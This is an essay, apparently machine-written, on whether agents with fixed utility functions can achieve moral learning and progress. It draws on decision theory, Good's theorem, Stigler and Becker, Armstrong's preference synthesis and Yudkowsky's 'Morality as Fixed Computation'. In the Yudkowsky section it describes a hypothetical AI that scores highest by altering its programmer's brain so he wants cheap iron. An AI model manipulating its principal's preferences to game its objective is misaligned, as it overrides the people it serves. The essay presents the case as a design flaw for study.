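# Moral learning and moral progress in agents whose utility functions are fixed

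## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent with such a function prefers the action with the higher expected number, and if the function never changes, neither does the agent's ranking of outcomes. Moral improvement looks like a change in that ranking, as when a man who saw nothing wrong with slavery comes to find it intolerable. It is therefore unclear whether such an agent can become morally better, or what that would mean.

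An earlier form of this difficulty comes from David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on preferences, by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, his followers conclude that a critic can fault preferences only for being inconsistent or for resting on a false belief. On that view, a consistent agent with true beliefs has nothing left to learn about how to rank outcomes. Some opponents reply that preferences are themselves a kind of belief. Others appeal to meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, an addict may want to smoke and also want to lose that desire.

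### Utility functions and expected utility

Suppose a woman is choosing between fish and beans for supper, and does not know whether fish feel pain. She prefers the taste of fish but would hate to eat an animal that had suffered. She assigns a utility of 1 to eating fish if they feel no pain, 0 if they do, and 0.7 to eating beans. If she puts the chance that fish feel pain at 10%, the expected utility of eating fish is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This is higher than 0.7, so she chooses the fish. She would switch to beans if she put the chance above 30%.

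The 0.7 measures her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proposed offering a person a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and finding the chance of the best at which she would be equally happy with the gamble or the middle outcome for certain. For this woman the chance is 70%. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying her three numbers by four and adding one gives 5, 1 and 3.8, which describe the same preferences. For the same reason, nobody can use the numbers to compare her satisfaction with another person's.

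The utilities measure how desirable the outcomes are to the agent, not how morally good they are, so a cruel person can have as orderly a utility function as a kind one. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, as is usual, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics would work equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

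A single scale requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, which people may not be able to do. Some people probably cannot say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) further argues that some human values may have no common measure, and that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. A fully specified utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, is therefore already an idealisation of a human being.

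### Values, learning and progress

An agent's terminal values are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental values are the things it values because they lead to something else. The woman at supper cares about animal suffering terminally. If she comes to favour beans because they spare animals pain, she values beans instrumentally. The difference matters because a new fact can destroy an instrumental value while leaving the terminal value behind it unchanged.

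Moral learning is a change in an agent's moral judgements produced by evidence, argument or experience. Philosophers disagree about whether the word "learning" implies that the change was good. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, calls learning "a success term", so that a person who has learned must have got something right. To avoid choosing a moral theory, he lists features that many theories share: moral inquiry is impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority, it guides thought and action, and it concerns harm and benefit to anyone affected. Bina (2024), in *Normative Ethics and Agency in Progress*, treats moral learning as a neutral description that covers bad examples as well as good ones. The neutral usage is more convenient for the present question because it lets us ask whether any piece of learning was an improvement.

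An experiment shows why moral learning and moral progress need separating. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants read the outcome of each choice before seeing the next dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions. When the cost–benefit option always turned out well, the share choosing it rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. When following the rule always turned out well, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Both groups were learning from experience, but they moved in opposite directions because the experimenters had arranged opposite outcomes. Whether either group ended up with a better way of deciding depends on whether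 life outside the experiment resembles the version it saw.

Moral progress is a change for the better, by some stated moral standard, in judgements, conduct, institutions or values. The standard has to be stated because "better" alone leaves largely open which changes count. Bina makes this point about the philosopher Dale Jamieson's minimal definition, on which progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. Bina also distinguishes two senses of moral progress. In the broad sense, it is any morally welcome change, whatever caused it, such as an economy becoming fairer. In the narrow sense, it is progress in morality itself, in people's norms, sentiments and moral reasoning. An agent with fixed values could easily contribute to progress in the broad sense, since its conduct may have better and better effects. The harder question is whether it could also contribute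 to progress in the narrow sense.

Luck complicates both moral learning and moral progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) argue that an architect who changes a design at random, and happens to improve it, has not made progress in designing the house. Value drift is a change in terminal values that no evidence or reason explains. It might improve someone's values by chance, but that would not be progress either. If each step of the drift is random and independent of the person's past values, the drift is a random walk, and there is no reason to expect the next step to be an improvement.

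### Armstrong's statement of the question

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, put the question in its present form in a 2019 research agenda. He wanted a method for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function that an artificial agent could safely pursue. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained that he wanted something stable that would not drift in a direction nobody could control. He had no special admiration for utility functions, but he thought that agents able to edit their own minds would come under pressure to adopt them anyway.

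The synthesis starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A person forms these by comparing two cases in her own mental model of a situation that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, or walking down an alley rather than avoiding it. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly she feels. Since nobody has considered every situation, the method fills gaps with the answers she would give to hypothetical questions, which are kept short so that asking them does not create new preferences. An algorithm then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up by weight. Her meta-preferences adjust the weights, so a wish to be more generous gives her generous preferences more weight. The result is a utility function for that person at that time. *Full toy model for preference learning*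 runs the procedure on a simple invented agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* doubts that the procedure would work as proposed, because it relies on many hand-designed parts and because people often say things about how to reason about their own values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Even if the procedure worked, the moral question would remain. Armstrong designed the synthesis to remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but he accepts that it would keep a person's vices, so a selfish or bigoted person would get a selfish or bigoted utility function. He also does not want to refine the preferences until they all agree with one another, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences reach that state most easily,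 and that pushing towards it risks throwing away things people care about.

Section 4.6 of the agenda takes up the cost of stability. Many people regard change and moral growth as part of who they are. Armstrong expects human values to settle down in any case, and asks whether the wish for growth can survive this without turning into a random walk through possible preferences. He separates several processes that might satisfy it:

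- People can become more skilled, more powerful and more knowledgeable while wanting the same things.
- Learning a fact can resemble moral learning, because people do not distinguish well between terminal and instrumental goals. Armstrong imagines someone who wishes to be an anarchist if, and only if, anarchism turns out to make humanity flourish most.
- A society that takes everyone's preferences into account roughly equally can make moral progress although no individual's preferences change.
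- Professional roles, contracts and alliances can alter people's behaviour, and sometimes their values, in ways that serve the values they began with.
- People could schedule a change in advance, such as a slow shift towards less selfish values. Armstrong says that this feels like a cheat, since they already know where they will end up.
- People could let their values move within set limits, and pay for it in lost efficiency, because they prize continued moral learning as a process.

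### What exactly is fixed

The phrase "fixed utility function" covers three different situations, and moral learning has a different scope in each.

In the simplest case, the agent already knows the value of every outcome, as the woman at supper knows her three numbers. She can still discover whether fish feel pain, and the discovery may change what she orders and what she thinks it right to order. But no discovery can persuade her that the outcome in which a fish suffers should be valued at 0.2 instead of 0. All her moral learning is therefore about which outcomes her actions lead to.

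A utility function can also fix the value of every outcome before the agent has worked those values out. Suppose the woman has no number for the painful fish supper, only a principle that equal suffering counts equally, whoever suffers. The principle and the facts together imply a number, but she hasn't worked it out. When she does, she may be as shaken as a convert, although her utility function has not changed. In this case she can learn through argument and reflection as well as observation. Armstrong's own construction is another example. It depends on millions of hypothetical preferences that nobody has observed, so any real machine would have to use an approximation, which it could keep improving.

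Finally, the fixed thing may be a rule for learning values from evidence. This approach, called value learning, treats the correct utility function as unknown and updates beliefs about it. Suppose the woman now thinks there is an even chance that fish feel pain. She also gives equal probability to two utility functions that differ only in how they value a fish supper if fish feel pain. One assigns it 0 and the other 0.9, so she values it at the average, 0.45. The expected utility of ordering fish is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, slightly higher than that of the beans. Then she meets something that her rule counts as evidence about values, perhaps the considered judgement of people she trusts, and her confidence in the function that assigns 0 rises to 80%. Her value for the supper if fish feel pain falls to 0.18, and the expected utility of ordering fish falls to 0.59, so she orders beans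 even though she has learned nothing new about fish.

An agent of this last kind can revise its estimates of what is valuable for its own sake, which the woman with three known numbers cannot do. But the rule determines what counts as evidence, so if the rule is bad, the agent's estimates may get worse as it learns, with no way for it to notice by its own standards.

### Changed beliefs and a changed mapping

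A change of judgement in any of these cases can be split into a change in beliefs about logical and empirical questions and a change in the mapping from possible beliefs to the values they imply. The mapping specifies what a person would value under each set of beliefs she might hold. This split appears in the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, an online essay about whether civilisation is heading for utopia or dystopia, where one commenter proposed it for what people loosely call value drift. Another commenter argued that most of what people call bad values comes from mistakes about the world and about moral philosophy, which later reflection may correct.

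Write b for the beliefs and m for the mapping, with 1 for before and 2 for after. The whole change in a judgement is then

m₂(b₂) − m₁(b₁) = [m₁(b₂) − m₁(b₁)] + [m₂(b₂) − m₁(b₂)].

The first bracket is the part due to new beliefs, and the second is the part due to a new mapping. For the woman with three known numbers, the judgement can be the margin by which she prefers fish to beans, which starts at 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2. She reads some biology and raises the chance that fish feel pain to 50%, which lowers the margin to −0.2. Over the following years, for no reason she could give, she grows callous and comes to rate the painful fish supper at 0.8, which brings the margin back to +0.2. Someone who saw only her first and last orders would see no change, even though she had learned something and then drifted.

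The sizes of the two parts depend on which is counted first. If the callousness were counted first, it would add 0.08 to the margin and the biology would subtract 0.08, instead of 0.4 each. So the split shows clearly whether the mapping changed, but much less clearly how much of a change to attribute to it.

Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formalizes the part due to belief. Each complete possible world has a utility u that never changes, and the utility U of a proposition is the probability-weighted average of u over the worlds where it is true. When the agent becomes certain of a new proposition A, her utility for X becomes U(A ∩ X), the value X already had in the worlds where A holds. If the woman became certain that fish feel pain, her utility for the fish supper would fall to 0, but the utility of each world would stay the same. Also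 in 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences and new information can explain much of what looks like preference change, including addiction and fashion. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff think this claim is too strong because formal models of belief-driven change have turned out to be very restrictive.

In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues give one reason for such doubts. They argue that preferences can also change when the agent discovers possibilities she had not foreseen, or when nobody can specify any change in belief. A mapping defined over the beliefs an agent might hold has no entry for an idea she could not yet have formed. The dilemma experiment raises a different problem. Maier and colleagues model some learners as estimating how often each strategy ends well, which is clearly a belief. They model others as keeping a single running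 score for each strategy, which goes up or down when a result seems morally better or worse than expected. When that score changes, it is hard to say whether a belief or a value has changed.

With those reservations, the split makes the opening puzzle more exact. A fixed utility function rules out changes in the mapping, and therefore value drift. The agent can still change its beliefs, but what counts as a change of belief depends on which of the three things is fixed. An agent that knows the value of every outcome can change its mind only about the facts. One that hasn't yet computed those values can also change its mind about what they imply. A value learner has beliefs about which values are correct, though metaethicists dispute whether there is anything for such beliefs to be right or wrong about. This question also came up in the comments. One commenter asked why, if bad values are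 just mistakes, the same shouldn't be true of a machine that wants only to make paperclips, and another asked whether most good values might be mistakes as well.

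## Learning facts that change which actions are right

Even when an agent already knows the value of every outcome, new facts can lead it to conclude that an action it thought right is wrong.

Take a simpler version of the woman at supper, with new numbers. Eating fish is worth +1 to her. If fish feel pain, she subtracts 5, which makes the supper worth −4. Going without fish is worth 0. She might also be unsure whether 5 is the right penalty, but suppose for now that she is certain of it. If p is her credence, or degree of belief, that fish feel pain, the expected utility of eating fish is

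(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p.

At a credence of 0.1, the expected utility of eating the fish is +0.5, so she eats it and sees nothing wrong with doing so. Then she reads some studies of how fish react to injury, and her credence rises to 0.6. The expected utility of eating the fish is now −2, so she refuses it. She may tell her friends that eating fish is wrong, and feel ashamed of what she ate last month. Yet she still values the three outcomes at +1, −4 and 0.

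Her verdict flips when her credence passes 0.2, so a change from 0.19 to 0.21 would reverse it but a change from 0.3 to 0.9 would not. How dramatic a moral conversion looks is therefore a poor guide to how much the person has learned.

### Good's theorem

Suppose that, while her credence is still 0.1, someone offers her a free and conclusive test of whether fish feel pain. There is a 90% chance the test will show that they don't, in which case she will eat the fish and get +1. There is a 10% chance it will show that they do, in which case she will go without and get 0. Her expected utility is 0.9 with the test and 0.5 without it. The difference of 0.4 comes from the 10% chance of avoiding a supper worth −4.

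A less reliable test can also help. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the truth, her expected utility rises to 0.64. If it is right only 60% of the time, even a result indicating pain raises her credence in pain only to about 0.14. She would eat the fish whatever the result, so the test would not change her expected utility.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally: free evidence never lowers expected utility, and it raises it whenever it might lead to a better choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Write Cr(h, r) for the agent's credence that hypothesis h is true and the test gives result r, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a if h is true. Good's result is then

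Σᵣ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h, r) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ Σₕ Cr(h, r) u(a, h).

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act in advance and keeps it whatever the result. The left side can't be smaller, because the act she would pick in advance is still available after every result, and she abandons it only for something at least as good. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. If it gives each state the regime that works best there, it does at least as well as with any single national regime.

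The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Gathering the evidence does not affect the facts that determine how well each act turns out.
- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after seeing the evidence, with the same utility function.
- She updates by conditionalisation, which means that her new credence in a hypothesis equals her old credence in it given what she has learned.
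- The possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case.

An agent with fixed values keeps the same utility function when it learns new facts, but other agents might not. Suppose a film about fish farming would revolt the woman so much that she would refuse fish even if the film convinced her that fish feel nothing. By her present values, her expected utility is 0 if she watches it and 0.5 if she stays at home.

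The theorem also applies to expected results, not actual ones. With the 80% test, there is an 18% chance that a false alarm will lead the woman to give up a harmless supper.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, her evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. She can bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. If she looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she considers possible are even, so she bets on even and loses. If the hand is on an even number, she bets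 on odd and loses. She is therefore certain to lose 60 cents if she looks, even though looking is free.

One could object that people always know what their evidence is, so she could work out that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a theorem that depends on it is not a platitude. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Moral evidence may sometimes resemble the clock, since judging an animal's distress by watching it is also inexact. Merely being unsure of the evidence is less of a problem, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents who update on uncertain information using Richard Jeffrey's rule.

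Where the assumptions hold, a fixed agent has reason to keep looking for morally relevant facts, and can expect to act better by its own standards as it finds them. Whether it also acts better by other people's standards depends on its values. A cruel diner, for example, might assign −1 to eating fish because he dislikes the taste, but add 5 if the fish has suffered. If his credence that fish feel pain is 0.1, he expects −0.5 from ordering fish, so he doesn't order it. The conclusive test would let him eat fish only if they feel pain, which would raise his expected utility from 0 to 0.4, the same gain as the woman's.

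### Why new facts can feel like new values

When the woman sees fish on a menu, she feels disgust instead of calculating utilities, and she may be unable to tell whether the disgust comes from caring about something new or from believing something new. Once she has decided that eating fish is wrong, she may also forget her reasoning and treat the conclusion as a principle.

Armstrong's would-be anarchist wants anarchism only if it makes humanity flourish most. Suppose he reads history and economics for a year and becomes convinced that it does. He joins an anarchist group, stops voting and quarrels with his old friends about the police. His values are the same as before, although his friends think they have changed and he may think so too. If someone had asked him a year earlier what he would want if anarchism turned out to be best for people, he would have described the life he now leads.

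People can mix up means and ends in private life too. In Armstrong's example, a person wants to date someone because he believes it will make him happy and respected. He values happiness and respect, so if he is wrong that the relationship would bring them, he has no reason to want it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a related confusion in a case study that collected people's values on contentious topics, including abortion. It argues that conflicts between values are often illusory because one of the "values" is an ideological slogan. The value that first led someone to the slogan may not conflict with the other side's value.

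### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

If people can mistake new beliefs for new values, perhaps every apparent change in values is a change in beliefs. Stigler and Becker (1977) come close to this position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes and prices, including some unusual kinds of price.

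In their model, people combine the things they buy with time, skill and knowledge to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music, euphoria or social distinction. The utility function covers only these final products and never changes, but the money and time needed to produce them do change.

Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this without assuming a change of taste. They argue that listening builds skill, so each hour produces more enjoyment. Because the same enjoyment now takes less time, the listener seeks more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's future capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If he is unwilling to accept much less euphoria, he will take more and more heroin while enjoying it less and less.

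In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for its buyer. They explain fashion by a constant desire for distinction, which different clothes satisfy in different years. They also argue that old people give up their customs more slowly than young people because the old have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

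The same method would work on many moral changes. A man who learns to cook beans well may give up meat because a good meal without it now takes less effort, even though he cares no more about animals than before. A nurse who seems to grow more compassionate may have become better at noticing the distress she always wanted to relieve. If every moral change were like this, an agent with a fixed utility function could show everything people call moral growth.

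Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly. They ask readers to judge it by whether it predicts better than the alternative, and some of its predictions are quite specific. For example, a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use of it only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce its use a lot. But nobody can directly observe a person's capacity for euphoria or stock of musical skill. If an economist may always suppose that some hidden skill or belief changed at the right moment, no behaviour could count against fixed tastes, and the thesis would be only a way of describing people.

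### Telling changed beliefs from changed values

The fish example shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a person's beliefs or her utilities have changed. Two friends notice that the woman has stopped ordering fish. One thinks her credence in fish pain has risen from 0.1 to 0.6 while her penalty for it has stayed at 5, and the other thinks her credence is still 0.1 but her penalty has risen from 5 to 30. Both explanations give the supper an expected utility of −2, because 0.6 × 5 and 0.1 × 30 both equal 3. Her orders depend only on that product, so the friends could watch her at supper for years without learning which of them is right. Rosenberg (1985) makes the general point in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that preferences determine choice only together with expectations.

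The friends could make progress by offering her other choices.

| | Her belief changed | Her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that fish feel pain | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Penalty if they do | 5 | 30 |
| Expected utility of ordering fish | −2 | −2 |
| Most she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if fish feel pain | 60 cents | 10 cents |
| Value to her of a conclusive test | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Would she eat a fish supper worth 10 if she knew fish feel pain? | Yes | No |

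The ticket measures her belief, as long as a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not fish suffer. The supper worth 10 measures her values, because she already knows whether fish suffer when she chooses. The test works because she avoids fish under either explanation, so testing is useful to her only if it shows that fish don't suffer. She thinks that result is far more likely if her credence that they do is still 0.1.

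Evidence also comes from how an agent responds when a belief is discredited. Suppose the anarchist learns that the research that convinced him was fraudulent. If he wanted anarchism only as a means to human flourishing, he should give it up. If he remains an anarchist and offers no new evidence, anarchism has probably become an end for him, even if it began as a means. A follower of Stigler and Becker could reply that the anarchist has made friends in the movement and become good at organising, so he would now lose more by leaving. Ruling that out would require measuring those losses separately, or finding a case in which he could leave without them.

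### How much moral disagreement is about facts

The same distinction applies when two people disagree about what is right. They may have different values, or they may have the same values and different beliefs. The psychologist Elliot Turiel uses the term "informational assumptions" for beliefs about the world that shape moral judgements.

Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that American liberals and conservatives both condemn harm but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. In one study, 400 Americans rated how immoral six actions were and how vulnerable the target of each action was. Liberals tend to condemn three of the actions more strongly, such as detaining illegal immigrants for long periods, and conservatives the other three, such as burning the American flag.

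The researchers predicted the moral ratings first from political ideology alone, and then from ideology and vulnerability ratings together. Adding the vulnerability ratings shrank the standardised coefficient for conservatism, which measures the strength of its link with the moral ratings, from −0.47 to −0.29 for the actions that liberals condemn more, and from 0.39 to 0.26 for the actions that conservatives condemn more. Beliefs about vulnerability could therefore account for at most about a third to two fifths of the link between politics and moral judgement.

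Even this may overstate the role of factual belief. The researchers describe assumptions of vulnerability as not intrinsically moral, but they asked about vulnerability to "mistreatment" and "victimization" as well as harm, and they note that people often use these words for suffering from unjust treatment. Someone who thinks it wrong to burn a flag could easily agree that flags are vulnerable to mistreatment without holding any unusual factual beliefs about flags.

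Another of their studies fits this suspicion. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the flag and the Bible 2.38 on average for vulnerability but only 1.40 for being alive or having a mind. Conservatives rated both objects as more vulnerable than liberals did, but differences in how alive the objects seemed explained only about a quarter of that gap.

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, is the published version of this research and contains twelve studies, including an experiment. In *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Dolan (2026) describes how 506 participants read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged his refusal less immoral, while those who wrote about the homeless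 person's vulnerability judged it more immoral. Thinking about vulnerability can therefore change a moral judgement, although the writing task may have aroused sympathy as well as changing beliefs.

Goya-Tocchetto told Buffalo Insights that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". The 400-person study doesn't support a claim that strong, because ideology still predicted people's judgements after the researchers took vulnerability into account.

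*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives factual belief a larger role in public debates about the risks of AI. The study used several language models to break down arguments on this subject from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

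In about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about whether AI threatens human survival, claims about causes made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Values made up only 6.7% of the disagreements about jobs, but about a third of those about whether AI companions are good for people. In one pair about companions, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that a relationship with a chatbot was as good as one with a person, though he did not dispute that chatbots can reduce loneliness.

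Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the method could miss some conflicts. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises, which produced 42.5% of the value premises in their data. They also cite a separate project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk and likewise disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. But the results cover only the reasons that guests on one technology podcast gave in public, which may not be their real reasons.

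### Beliefs that serve values

People may adopt factual beliefs because they fit moral views they already hold. For example, a man might call flags vulnerable because he condemns burning them, rather than the reverse. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, which sets out the account of moral judgement that Womick and colleagues build on, describes a feedback loop in which acts that seem harmful come to seem immoral, and vice versa.

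The psychologist Jonathan Haidt offers a rival account. As *Spanning our differences* explains, he holds that people start from intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and disagree mainly because they weight these differently. If he is right, correcting someone's factual beliefs will often leave their moral judgement unchanged.

Rampy (2015) tried to test this directly in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives judged what matters morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In another, they read about an American, Iranian or fictional government that violated the rights of a minority. Their judgements did not differ significantly between the versions in either experiment.

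Rampy takes this as support for the view that people use factual beliefs to justify moral judgments they have already made. But the experiments changed the setting of a story and did not correct anyone's beliefs. Someone who thinks governments should never violate minority rights has no reason to judge Iran and the United States differently, however carefully she considers the facts.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) provides stronger evidence that values interfere with factual learning. In its experiment, some participants read only an economic argument about the CPTPP, a trade agreement, while others read the same argument together with a stance on abortion. Among people who disagreed with the stance, adding it made the economic argument much less persuasive, whether the argument was for or against the agreement.

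People may reasonably trust a source less on one subject if they think it is badly wrong about another. But the arguments about trade were the same in both versions, and readers could have judged them on their merits.

The bets described earlier would not expose a rationalisation, because someone who has deceived herself will bet on her belief as readily as anyone. A better test is to rule out the fact she cites for a judgement. If she promptly finds another reason for it, the judgement probably did not depend on the first. Historians cannot run this test on the dead, which is one reason it is still disputed whether defenders of slavery were mistaken about the facts or believed whatever suited them.

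Rationalisation also violates the assumption in Good's theorem that the agent updates by conditionalisation. Suppose the woman's credence in fish pain is 0.25. Eating fish has an expected utility of −0.25, so she goes without. She then reads a review of the research, which she would find reassuring whatever it contained, because she misses the taste of fish. Her credence falls to 0.1 and she orders the fish. Although the review was free and her utility function never changed, reading it lowered her expected utility by 0.25, judged by her original credence.

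## Working out what fixed values imply

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody knew whether it was true until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of an AI system. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer code long. The axioms of mathematics had implied the hypothesis all along, but people who were certain of every axiom were still unsure whether it was true.

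An agent's values can be like this. The woman at supper, for example, had only a principle about equal suffering and no number for the fish. If she already knows everything about fish, more facts won't help her, and she needs to think about what her principle implies.

However, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* illustrates the gap between truth and proof with the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the claim were false, a finite search would find a counterexample, which would disprove it. So if the axioms could neither prove nor disprove the claim, it would have to be true, and facts about numbers would settle a question that the axioms left open. It is much less clear that anything settles the questions a person's moral principles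 leave open.

### Morality as a fixed question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, compared morality to a calculation in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). The moral philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this summary was wrong, and explained why by describing a badly designed machine.

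Suppose a programmer builds a powerful AI to do whatever he wants. The AI gives a score of 20 to a world in which he weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, 60 to a world in which he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it, and 0 to a world in which he has one but wants the other. He now weakly wants X, which is scarce. Y might be iron atoms, which are easy to supply. The AI gets the best score by altering his brain until he strongly wants iron, and then making a lot of it. A rule against altering him would not solve the problem, because even talking to a person alters him.

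Yudkowsky compares the mistake in this design to building a calculator that, when someone presses 2, + and 3, is designed to predict what it will display instead of computing 2 + 3 as an ordinary calculator does.

If the ordinary calculator displays 6 for 2 + 3, it has made an error, because the answer is 5 whatever the screen shows. The self-predicting calculator has to give the number it will display, so any number it displays is correct, whether 5, 6 or 4,000. An error requires the answer given to differ from the correct answer, so this calculator can't make one.

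If a person's moral question were "What will I decide to do?", she would be right if she decided that slavery was acceptable, and right again if she later decided that it was not. Changing her mind could never correct a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people are asking something more like how to keep others from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, along with about a thousand other things. They cannot state this question in full, just as a calculator cannot print out its own circuits, but they can still answer it wrongly.

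One commenter objected that people sometimes train themselves to want what is easy to get, as ascetics do. Another replied that ascetics change only their instrumental values and keep their terminal ones, but admitted that this would be hard or impossible to test.

Yudkowsky allows that moral arguments can change a person's terminal values, and even what she counts as a moral argument, as long as the changes grow out of her starting point. On his view, then, only the starting point and its rules for change are fixed. Such a person is more like an agent with a fixed rule for learning values than like the woman who knows the value of every supper.

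### Ord's objection

Ord replied that he couldn't tell where a person's question was supposed to come from. If it is whatever she would want after hearing the best facts and arguments, Yudkowsky has returned to the summary he rejected. If it depends on what she wants now, it may have to be tied to a particular time. Ord asked whether, if her preferences changed next year, she would then mean something different by "should" or would have been mistaken at one of the two times.

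Yudkowsky answered that "where it comes from" could mean several things. Evolution and culture caused her to have Q, a machine could learn Q by examining her brain, and she would appeal to Q itself if she had to justify an answer. He described Q as an initial state that includes a specification of how it changes, and called the result of following those changes through "extrapolated volition".

Ord tested this with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no argument would change her mind after that. Ord asked whether her question is "What maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" Yudkowsky replied that her question contains both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. Her extrapolated volition may well be to maximise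 everyone's pleasure, and he thought that "should" refers to this.

On this account, Mary is mistaken before she hears the arguments, by a standard she already has. "Should" can therefore keep the same meaning throughout her life, which answers Ord's question about dates. But the reply also brings him closer to Ord's original summary than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. The main remaining difference is that Mary's starting state determines which changes count. A drug that made her love everyone would give her the same values as the arguments would, but Yudkowsky would not treat the drug as showing what she should have wanted.

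Ord also asked whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose that Mary at 20 approves of the values she will have at 40, and at 40 approves of those she will have at 60, but at 20 would reject those she will have at 60. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress", and added that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. This reply doesn't settle the question, because a person could also become corrupt by small steps, each of which she approved at the time.

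Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky separated the influences he approved of from the others. Yudkowsky gave learning a fact as an example of an approved influence and taking a drug as an example of an unapproved one. He would not define the approved influences as "all relevant arguments", because the word "relevant" already assumes the distinction. He also could not let the extrapolated volition define itself, because that definition, like a calculator that predicts its own output, would either never produce an answer or allow any answer. He conceded that hearing the same arguments in different orders might lead a person to "distinct attractors", meaning different sets of values that would each be stable once reached.

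### Assigning probabilities to what already follows

If Mary's starting state does settle what she should value, she is uncertain about the result of a calculation. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a person who knows a computer's program but can't predict its output. They may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know everything about the computer but not have done the calculation, which might be whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Only the second case is logical uncertainty, which the person can resolve by thinking, without learning anything new about the world.

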